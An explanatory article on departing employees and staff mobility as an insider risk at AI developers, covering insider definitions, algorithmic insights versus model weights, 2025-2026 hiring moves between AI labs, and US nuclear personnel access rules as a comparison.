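# Departing employees and staff mobility as an insider risk at AI developers

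## What a departing insider is

A departing insider is a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation, is leaving or has left, and still has some of its knowledge, its files or a working login. At companies that build advanced AI systems, the term includes researchers, engineers and managers who go to a rival or start their own company. They all take know-how with them, and some also take files or keep an account that nobody has closed. Employers and governments worry about this because know-how makes up much of one AI developer's advantage over another. Changing jobs is also an ordinary freedom and one of the ways techniques spread through an industry, so measures against leavers can restrict workers and slow that spread.

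Security specialists developed their ideas about insiders well before today's AI companies existed, partly in the nuclear industry and mostly with current staff in mind. It is unclear how well those ideas apply to someone who resigned last month.

### Insiders and the design basis threat

Guidance for nuclear operators from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020 revision), defines an insider as an individual "with authorized access" to facilities, activities or sensitive information who "could commit, or facilitate" harmful unauthorised acts. The definition includes people who have done nothing wrong and may never do so. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) teaches the same thing in its *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, where an insider is someone whose access would let them do damage,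 including by accident or mistake.

According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access to places, equipment and computer systems; authority to carry out operations and perhaps give orders to colleagues; and knowledge of the site and its defences. One of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the plant could still issue a counterfeit delivery order. When an insider resigns, their authority ends with the job, but their access lasts until somebody switches it off, and their knowledge remains, although it goes out of date.

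The IAEA also sorts insiders by what they are prepared to do. An unwitting insider does not intend harm, but an adversary exploits them, for instance through a malicious link in an email. A passive insider knowingly gives an adversary information and does nothing more. An active insider takes part, for example by disabling an alarm or stealing material, and may or may not be willing to use violence. The IAEA expects passive insiders and nonviolent active ones to stop if they think they are likely to be identified. This assumption fits departing employees poorly. A researcher who tells a new employer how the old one trained its models acts roughly like a passive insider, but people already know where the researcher has gone, so being identified as a former employee is no deterrent.

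Nuclear regulators specify the adversaries a plant must be able to defeat, including insiders, in a description called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the attackers have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which can be active (letting them in, disabling alarms, joining the fight), passive (providing information) or both. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described a more modest version from the 1990s, with one team of three attackers and a single passive insider who could describe the plant but took no part in the assault. Operators can design against a stated threat, and inspectors can test the result. Regulators must also decide which insiders to include, and a person who left the plant last month could supply much of what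 that passive insider supplied.

### Whether former staff count

Read literally, the IAEA's definition no longer covers people once their authorisation ends. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper for the Nautilus Institute on the systems that control nuclear weapons, uses a wider definition, under which the threat can come from anyone with a "current or former association" with an institution who, because of it, holds information or materials that make harm possible. Schouten cites a review by Mundie and colleagues that found 42 definitions of "insider" and "insider threat", only four of which included ex-employees.

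Two government bodies now use the wider reading. Until May 2023, NPSA defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. It then switched to any person who "has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. Its stated reasons were that people also cause harm unintentionally, that most definitions in the literature are based on access rather than malice, and that partners such as the US government had made similar changes. It also wanted separate words for everyone on the inside and the few who pose a threat. The change added leavers to the British definition, but none of NPSA's stated reasons was about them.

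The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses similar wording. Its *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge. CISA gives two definitions of the threat. The general one covers harm that an insider does through authorised access or an understanding of the organisation, while the one for CISA's own department mentions only authorised access. An engineer who has left and lost access but still knows the organisation falls under the general definition but probably not the departmental one.

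A definition can include former staff and still miss most of what they might do. Schouten quotes one by Cappelli and colleagues that covers former employees who intentionally exceeded or misused their access to a network, system or data. That definition fits a copied file well but a remembered idea poorly, because the person learned it while doing their job normally.

The narrow usage survives in writing about AI. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or tamper with a company's internal models. This is reasonable for a paper about harm done with or to the models themselves, since someone without a login can't reach them.

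The choice of definition depends on what the organization is protecting. The insider problem ends for a system when the person's account closes, but it has no natural end for knowledge. Taken strictly, the wide definitions make every former employee an insider for life, which covers too many people to be much use to a security team. A narrower definition of a departing insider, as someone who is leaving or has left and still holds something of value, is more workable, but only if it specifies what that thing is.

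### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A leading model has many billions of them, stored in files far too large for anyone to memorise. A person who wants the weights has to copy them, which takes access, time and either a network connection or a storage device. A security team can restrict and monitor all of these.

An algorithmic insight is a non-public technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Some improve how a model is trained, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data at scale. Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply. A third group makes a finished model run faster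 or give better answers. Developers can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, often in several of these at once.

The technical secrets a departing employee knows vary greatly in size. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, far too many to recite to a new employer, while a tuning trick can fit in a few sentences. Small insights can still be important. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through a conversation at a party. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that the algorithmic knowledge foreign spies want is sometimes only a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying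 on AI companies*.

The two assets also differ in what a recipient gains. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. An insight is useful only once somebody builds with it, but it can then improve successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the recipient needs the computing power, data and engineers to act on an insight. This requirement is a real obstacle for most thieves but hardly one for rival AI developers, which many departing employees join.

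Remembered knowledge is broader than insights in this sense, because it includes what a team tried and found useless. Such knowledge may never reach the final code, but it can be expensive to acquire, and someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a competitor the expense of repeating them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one of its models, and noted that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. Failed experiments account for only part of the difference, because the servers are also used for other purposes.

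### Four ways a departure causes loss

The simplest case is the employee who copies files before leaving. This is usually deliberate, though not always malicious. Researchers keep code and notes on personal devices for convenience, and a person can leave with a confidential notebook through carelessness. Access controls can help prevent this kind of loss, but a control that only checks permission will allow the copying because the employee is still entitled to open the files. The employer needs monitoring that detects unusual volumes or destinations, and a patient insider can evade even that. The IAEA warns nuclear operators about "protracted theft", in which someone repeatedly removes quantities too small for the instruments to detect. The digital equivalent would be copying a few documents a week over the last six months of a job.

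Residual access means accounts, devices or permissions that still work after the person has gone. It can occur without any bad intent by the leaver, because the lapse is the employer's. It causes harm only if somebody uses the access, who may be a stranger with a stolen password. In principle, access controls can eliminate this risk. The IAEA tells operators to cancel access and change keys and passwords when a job ends. CISA's 2026 guidance includes similar steps for involuntary separations, which Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists as removing physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and allowing no unescorted visits afterwards. An employer that applies such steps only to dismissals will miss the people at issue here, such as a researcher who resigns, perhaps on good terms, to join a competitor.

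It is much harder to stop former employees from using remembered knowledge in a new job. They may do so without bad intent, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they might not even recognise that something they know is a proprietary insight. Closing their accounts doesn't remove what they remember, so an employer can only act earlier, through compartmentalisation, which limits each person's access to the information their job needs. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights had no separate entry for former employees. The 2026 report on insights added one, and its experts rated the risk as feasible to exploit for every class of attacker they considered, down to an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Those ratings are the judgement of about twenty specialists, not a count of incidents, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They are better evidence that security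 specialists had to add former employees to the list of risks when they turned from protecting files to protecting ideas.

It is also the most debatable kind of loss, because what the old employer regards as leakage is, to the worker, the experience that makes others want to hire them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether the wider spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society, and they don't take a side.

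Another case is the employee who starts a competing venture while still on the payroll. The employee may take no files, but the employer loses working time, colleagues whom the founder recruits, and perhaps an idea that the founder develops privately instead of at work. Starting a company is always deliberate, but the founder may mean no harm and may sincerely believe the idea belongs to them. Access controls do little to prevent this because every login is legitimate. Authority matters more than in the other cases because a team leader can decide which projects to push and knows which colleagues are unhappy. Any remedy the employer has comes from the contract or from the duties that the law places on people while they are employed.

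A single departure can involve all four, and a dispute about a few downloaded files is sometimes a dispute about what the person knows.

### The legal instruments

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects it without any special contract. That protection can cover information a worker only remembers, though courts have to separate the secret from the worker's general skill.

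A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal or use specified confidential information. It leaves the worker free to take any job, so the employer has to detect and prove any breach. This is difficult when the information is a few sentences long and the worker may not know it was confidential.

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a time after leaving. The employer does not have to prove that the worker misused confidential information, so the term also binds people who would never have done so and keeps them out of the work they are best at.

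During garden leave, the leaver is still employed and paid, but the employer keeps them away from work and from rivals. The employer bears more of the cost this way, and the leaver's knowledge has time to go out of date. The value of that delay depends on the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years, so six months of garden leave could outlast the usefulness of one secret but make little difference to another that the same person knows.

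## Hiring between AI companies and the founding of new ones, 2025 to 2026

The risk from departing insiders depends partly on how many people leave and how many of them join competitors. The best public figures come from outside firms that count career moves in online profiles, and each firm counts differently.

### How many people move

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures predate the big recruiting campaign Meta began in summer 2025.

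SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The dates also don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job. SignalFire counted all employees, not only those with technical knowledge, and left out xAI because it was too new. It measured Meta as a whole because Meta's AI group has no separate LinkedIn page. Meta laid off many thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, so its 64% figure is a poor guide to how many AI researchers chose to leave.

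Keeping 80% of recruits for two years means losing roughly 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing roughly 18%. SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Apple. The comparison is loose because the AI figures cover recent recruits in every kind of job, and recent recruits tend to leave more often than longer-serving staff. OpenAI probably lost people faster than the large technology companies did, but Anthropic and DeepMind may not have.

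*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives and non-technical staff. This sample is closer to the group that matters here, although some of the people who know most are executives. Zeki's main measure is how many people a company hires for each one who leaves.

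| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Technical hires per leaver (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |
| xAI | no figure | no figure |

The number of hires per leaver depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two companies each lose 10 of every 100 staff in a year, one that doubles in size must hire 110 people, or 11 per leaver, while one that grows by 10% must hire 20, or 2 per leaver. The gap between Anthropic's 22 and DeepMind's 2 therefore doesn't mean that DeepMind's people are eleven times as likely to quit. Zeki puts average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the 2025 ratios, those rates imply that for every 100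 such staff at the start of the year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. This calculation is rough because growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, but it ranks the two companies in the same order as SignalFire's figures.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, though slower growth may explain part of the fall. The firms' counts also differ. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives a SignalFire figure of two engineers joining Meta for each one who left over the previous year, while Zeki's figure is three. Start-ups in general are growing much more slowly. In January 2026, the venture-backed companies covered by Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* made 26,030 hires and had 20,378 departures, or 1.3 hires per departure.

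An employer worried about secrets will care more about where people go than how many leave. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. It attributed part of this to Anthropic being new and fashionable and DeepMind being large, with many long-serving staff. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and the number could be small.

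### Meta's campaign for its superintelligence lab

Meta's hiring campaign began in June 2025 with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake for $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. According to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, alongside Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub.

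Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself. OODA Loop lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple among the companies whose staff he approached. Keenable's *The AI talent war*, an automated compilation of press reports, counts 13 researchers who joined Meta in June 2025, eight of them directly from OpenAI. That count is approximate and covers only moves that the press reported.

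The figures for pay are also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was competing for the same people. The largest reported package, $1.5 billion over six years, went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who joined Meta in October 2025. The Next Web qualified that figure with "if accurate". Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

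Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, compared Meta's recruiting to a break-in at his home. The comparison implies that the researchers and their knowledge belong to OpenAI, which a departing researcher would dispute. Altman instead said that Meta had to go far down its list of candidates.

Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had worked at OpenAI earlier in their careers and returned there in August 2025 after less than a month at Meta. The reorganisation also led some of Meta's existing researchers to leave. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He then raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company in Paris, and recruited almost all of its founding team from Meta's research organisation. Meta had also cut about 600 jobs in research and AI infrastructure in October, while it was paying record sums to hire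 experienced staff from other companies.

The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta kept the model closed, although it had let anyone download the weights of its earlier Llama models. DeepMind has also become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. When companies publish less, more of what researchers know is still secret when they leave, so a departure can do the employer more harm.

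Secrecy may also encourage people to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. The timing is weak evidence, because much else changed at the same time. The current and former DeepMind employees Nolan interviewed talked about rivals' cash offers, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

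### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, left in late 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder. Her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls this the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. The company had not yet released a product, so investors were paying mostly for what its people knew and might do.

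California's ban on noncompetes makes it easy to start an AI company with employees from competitors, but also to lose them. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. After Murati refused, Meta began recruiting the company's founders individually, starting with Andrew Tulloch.

A larger group left in January 2026. Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, met Murati with two colleagues, told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that he have the final say on technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with his productivity. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, reports that the three had already been in talks with OpenAI and Meta about moving together. On 14 January, two days after the meeting, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph. An hour later,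 OpenAI's Fidji Simo announced that she had hired him, along with co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz (Drew, *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up; ServiceNow Is Still Hiring Young Engineers*). Two more people left the next day, one of them also for OpenAI.

The two sides disagree about why Zoph left. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a press report that Kahn and Goldman cite. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says her concerns were his performance and a relationship with a junior employee who did not report to him. Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him only after learning he would be leaving. He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as a reason, and that any suggestion otherwise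 was false and defamatory. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

The separate claim that Zoph passed confidential company information to competitors has much less support. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* attributes it to one unnamed source who spoke to Wired, which is not enough to establish it. The article adds that OpenAI would be the obvious candidate, but this is a guess. Simo's reply was about ethical concerns in general, and Zoph's denial was about the reasons the company gave him for his dismissal, so neither directly addresses the claim.

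OpenAI's own account still points to a practical problem, because a security team can't apply special measures to an employee it doesn't know is leaving. Simo said that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. During that time, a chief technology officer with the access his job required was talking to a competitor, apparently before his employer knew that he might leave. Offboarding normally starts when someone gives notice, and in this case the company had two days. None of this implies wrongdoing, because most people look for a new job while they still have the old one.

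Moving as a group also makes compartmentalisation less effective, because colleagues who leave together can combine what they know at the next company.

OpenAI may have wanted something other than secrets. Kahn and Goldman think higher pay, better access to computing power and clearer product plans all probably drew people away. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. If so, the hiring could hurt a competitor even if the new employees never revealed anything.

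More founders left over the following months. By April 2026, five members of the founding group were at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI, which has gone to court over departing staff, according to The Next Web. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, rejoined OpenAI in July after months of illness (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). By then Zoph had left OpenAI for the second time, five months after his return (Fortune, 2026).

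Thinking Machines survived these losses. In November 2026, Statsenko reported on the Russian news site rb.ru that a third of the team had left but that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* describes talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The talks may not lead to a deal, but they suggest that investors still value the company highly without most of its founders. It has also recruited from rivals. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, came from Meta and became chief technology officer.

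Murati's departure has also benefited outsiders, because her company has released the kind of work that OpenAI might have kept to itself. Its first product, Tinker, lets researchers and developers adapt openly available language models for their own purposes, and its staff have published several papers and articles on training methods.

### Hire-and-license deals

A large company can also obtain a start-up's leaders and technology by agreement, through a hire-and-license deal in which it pays to license the technology and hires the founders and selected researchers. Much of the money goes to the start-up's shareholders, and the start-up carries on with the remaining staff. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using and selling its technology. Because the start-up has agreed to the transfer, it has little ground to object when its former employees use the licensed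 know-how in their new jobs.

In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had founded after leaving Google in 2021, and to rehire both founders with some of their researchers. Google made a similar deal in July 2025, for a reported $2.4 billion, with Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, just after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf fell through. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small group of colleagues joined Google DeepMind. Most of the staff stayed, and another start-up, Cognition, agreed within days to buy the rest of the company. Meta's deal with Scale AI was similar, except that Meta bought a minority stake.

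These agreements settle permission and price in advance, which is better than disputing them in court later. They can hurt employees who are not offered a new job, since their company has lost its leaders and perhaps its prospects. Critics also object that the large company gets most of the benefits of a takeover while possibly avoiding a review by competition authorities.

The companies with most reason to worry about a deal are sometimes not parties to it, because a start-up's employees may know its customers' secrets and the start-up can only give permission to use its own. Scale AI, for example, prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors and had no right to sell Meta what its employees knew about those customers' work.

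Such deals also do not keep people in place for long. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, but left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google had paid to bring him back. Google still has whatever rights it bought from his old start-up, Character.AI, but that agreement was never meant to cover what he has since learned about Google's own research.

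### Departures and new companies in 2026

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, also left Google for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have now left DeepMind, according to Zeki. Three OpenAI executives, including Bill Peebles, who had led the video app Sora, announced their departures in April 2026, according to Fortune. Fortune also lists the departure of OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, in July.

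Many of the most senior employees are leaving to start companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in London. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google DeepMind. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had a team of 43 and had raised $1.2 billion by 2 December.

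Such sums change the risk from people who leave to found companies. A few researchers starting a company would once have had little of the computing power, data and engineering staff needed to use an algorithmic insight. Dean writes that his company is already running experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. Other new companies may find this harder. Kahn and Goldman note that young labs can struggle to get enough AI chips even when they have the money, because chip makers prioritise their biggest customers.

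Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one of Discovery Loop's investors. It will share in the profits if its former employees succeed, so it has a reason to tolerate some use of what they learned at Google.

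## What nuclear rules do when a worker leaves

Many nuclear workers move between plants, some of them several times a year, though people tend to picture them spending a whole career at one site. US regulations provide for this movement in detail, which makes them relevant to AI companies, where researchers often change employers after a few years. They are an imperfect model, however, because they protect the plant where a worker is about to start, while an AI company mostly wants protection from what its former staff do at their next job.

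### Deciding whom to trust

The main US rule is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to anyone the operator lets into the guarded parts of a plant without an escort, and to anyone who could harm safety or security through a computer, on site or remotely. The second group is the closest counterpart to AI engineers with privileged access. The operator must have "high assurance" that people in both groups are trustworthy and reliable.

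Before granting access, the operator investigates the applicant's identity, work history, credit, criminal record and reputation. References can't be close relatives or people who live with the applicant. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses applicants with a standard test, and interviews them if the scores raise concerns or the job is critical to the plant. Applicants must consent in writing and may correct mistakes in what the operator finds. They may withdraw their consent, but other operators can see that they did.

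For the work-history check, the operator must try to question every employer from the past year and, for each month of the two years before that, the employer where the applicant worked longest. The applicant must explain why each job ended and whether the employer would take them back. If an employer refuses to answer or takes more than three business days, the operator can record this and confirm the job through another source, so the application can still proceed. These questions all concern character, so an employer could answer them fully without mentioning that the applicant knows something valuable.

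People with access must watch one another for behaviour that might endanger the plant and report any concerns. They learn to recognise such behaviour, pass an exam on it and take refresher training about once a year. They must also report their own arrests and serious court cases. Supervisors review each person annually. If a report casts doubt on someone's reliability, a reviewing official withdraws their access while investigating. Operators repeat criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or at least every three for some people, including those who designed the plant's defences or run its networks.

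Some of the evidence about such programmes is discouraging. Schouten describes colleagues' reluctance to report one another as a major challenge. He also recounts a 1991 study by Abrams of a US submarine base where roughly 1,000 service members were certified under the military's reliability programme for nuclear weapons. Within one year, certified people there committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. These four cases show that certification can miss dangerous people, though they don't give a failure rate for civilian plants. Behavioural observation is even less likely to identify a departing AI researcher, because someone considering a rival's offer may behave normally and has no arrest to report.

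### Workers who travel between plants

A US reactor shuts down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month. The operator brings in hundreds of temporary workers for the outage, and many then move to another plant. Repeating the full investigation each time would be slow and would mostly find what the last operator already knew. The rule therefore bases the checks on how long ago a worker last had access.

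| Time since last access | Main checks |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | Consent, personal history and identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Employment since the last access, within five business days after access resumes |
| More than 365 days but less than 3 years | The whole period since the last access, and a new psychological assessment |
| 3 years or more | The complete process for a new applicant |

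These shorter checks are for people whose previous access ended on good terms. Workers don't have to wait a year to return, and one who has been away for six months can regain access before the operator finishes the employment check. The time limits probably exist because nobody in the industry has been observing the worker in the meantime, so the evidence of their reliability goes out of date. Garden leave at an AI company has a different purpose, which is to let the leaver's knowledge go out of date.

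Operators share the results of their checks through a database, the Personnel Access Data System, so one operator can rely on checks that another has completed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry's common standard, supports this exchange. A contractor with an approved programme can keep its employees' authorisation current between jobs, but only an operator can grant access to a plant. Operators commit to the standard when they join the database. By writing it into their security plans, they also accept that it can be enforced like the NRC's own rules.

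The records also include unfavourable information about workers. In these rules, an "unfavourable termination" means that a worker lost access because of doubts about them, which may have nothing to do with how their job ended. If one operator has denied a worker access or terminated it unfavourably, no other operator may admit that worker, even under escort, without first completing the full process for a new applicant. An operator that learns something damaging about a worker must report it the same day to any other plant where the worker has access.

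Being denied access can end a career in the industry, so the Code of Federal Regulations gives workers some protection. They can learn the grounds for the decision, supply further information and ask for an impartial review by the operator's management, though they remain without access in the meantime. An operator that suspends access only because a check is late must not describe the suspension to anyone as a denial. If the check then finds no problems, the operator must remove the suspension from the worker's record.

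A researcher who resigned from an AI company in good standing would have a clean record in a system like this, however much they remembered. The system might warn a new employer about someone who had copied files at a previous job, but even that would be harder to do among AI companies. An accident at one nuclear plant damages the whole industry, so operators have good reason to warn each other honestly. AI companies compete for the same people, and one could easily use a bad report to punish someone for leaving. Thinking Machines and Barret Zoph, for example, have given conflicting accounts of his departure, and whoever ran a shared register would have had to decide what to record.

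### Ending access

Section 73.56 also limits residual access in two ways that work even if nobody remembers that a particular person has left. If a worker has been outside any approved access programme for more than 30 days in a row, the operator must end their access. At least every 31 days, a manager must also re-approve the list of people who may enter vital areas, which contain the equipment that matters most for safety. If the manager reads the list carefully, a former worker's name should stay on it for about a month at most.

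The IAEA's guide has six paragraphs on checks before hiring, nineteen on measures during employment and only one on what to do when employment ends. That paragraph also covers the end of a position or a contract, so it includes people who move to another role in the same organisation and no longer need their old permissions. It recommends a nondisclosure agreement to protect sensitive information, which is the only one of its exit measures that concerns what a person still knows. IAEA guidance does not bind governments or operators.

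A different rule, 10 CFR 25.33, covers the end of access to classified information and is reproduced in FindLaw's *Termination of access authorizations*. A person loses authorisation when they no longer need it, have been away from the relevant job for 90 days or more, or are no longer eligible. Someone who resigns normally stops needing the authorisation at once, so they don't keep it for the 90 days. In either of the first two cases, the employer must immediately notify the government agency responsible for security. The employer must also tell the person why the authorisation is ending and that they can be considered for reinstatement if they return to work that requires it.

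A representative of the employer then holds a security termination briefing. The representative explains a form called the Security Termination Statement, has the person complete it and sends the original to the agency. The procedure is inexpensive and makes it hard for people to argue later that they didn't know their duties continued. But it works by reminding people, so it mainly helps prevent carelessness and does little to stop someone who has already decided to break the rules.

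### The changes proposed in 2026

The NRC (2026) proposed in June to loosen several of these requirements, following an executive order to cut unnecessary burdens. Operators would need "reasonable" rather than "high" assurance that people are trustworthy. They would still check applicants' credit but would not have to repeat the check, because experience has shown that repeats add little. The agency thinks updated criminal records and behavioural observation reveal later problems better. Supervisors who see a worker regularly would no longer have to do an annual review. Operators would keep access records for three years after access ends instead of five, and would audit their own programmes every 36 months instead of every 24.

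Another change could affect departures more directly. The FBI runs a service that alerts subscribers when someone they have fingerprinted is arrested. Under the change, operators that joined such a service could wait ten years before repeating a criminal check, and could re-approve the list of people allowed into vital areas every six months instead of every 31 days. The alerts are a reasonable substitute for repeated criminal checks, but not for reviewing the list, because they don't reveal that somebody has changed jobs. A name that should have been removed could stay on the list for months.

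Workers away for more than 365 days would still need a new psychological assessment at most plants. Some new reactors could use a lighter programme that does not require one, if the operator showed that an attack could not cause a serious release of radiation even if guards and staff did not intervene. The proposal's draft guidance, the NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), still endorses the industry's common standard but lets operators follow the looser regulations where the two differ. A separate NRC (2026) rule updates the criteria for access to classified information. It was due to take effect on 26 October unless the agency received significant objections.

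The agency estimates that the whole June package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. That figure includes changes to drug testing and armed security, so it doesn't measure what the access checks cost. The proposal also partly reflects political pressure to deregulate. Even so, it is relevant to AI companies thinking of copying nuclear vetting, because the regulator with the most experience of it wants to drop repeated credit checks but keep employment checks after a gap.

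### Separate rules for know-how

Section 73.56 is meant mainly to prevent radiological sabotage, and the IAEA's guide covers both sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. Both concentrate on insiders, with good reason, since Schouten cites a finding by Bunn and Sagan that insiders carried out every known theft of nuclear material, alone or with outside help. A former worker without access can't steal uranium from the plant. They can still describe the plant to an attacker, but much of what they know is harmless or useful elsewhere. A technician who has learned to replace a pump safely at one reactor is more useful to the next, and the industry wants such knowledge to spread.

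Governments restrict some nuclear know-how through other laws. The US Atomic Energy Act defines a category called Restricted Data, which includes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. People who receive access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement that continues after their access ends, normally for life. The Act also makes disclosure a crime for anyone "being or having been" an employee of a licensed company, which explicitly includes former staff.

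A company can decide not to sue a former employee over a trade secret, or can license the secret to the new employer, but it can't release anyone from this duty to the state. But the duty doesn't tie people to an employer. An engineer can take classified knowledge from one government contractor to another and use it there, as long as the new project has the necessary authorisation.

The Department of Energy regulates exports of unclassified nuclear technology under 10 CFR Part 810. The rule covers assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including training, skills and working knowledge as well as documents. Americans can share most civil reactor technology with countries on an approved list. The department added Thailand to that list in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Americans generally need specific permission to share technology with other countries, or to share especially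 sensitive technology such as enrichment. Information already public is exempt.

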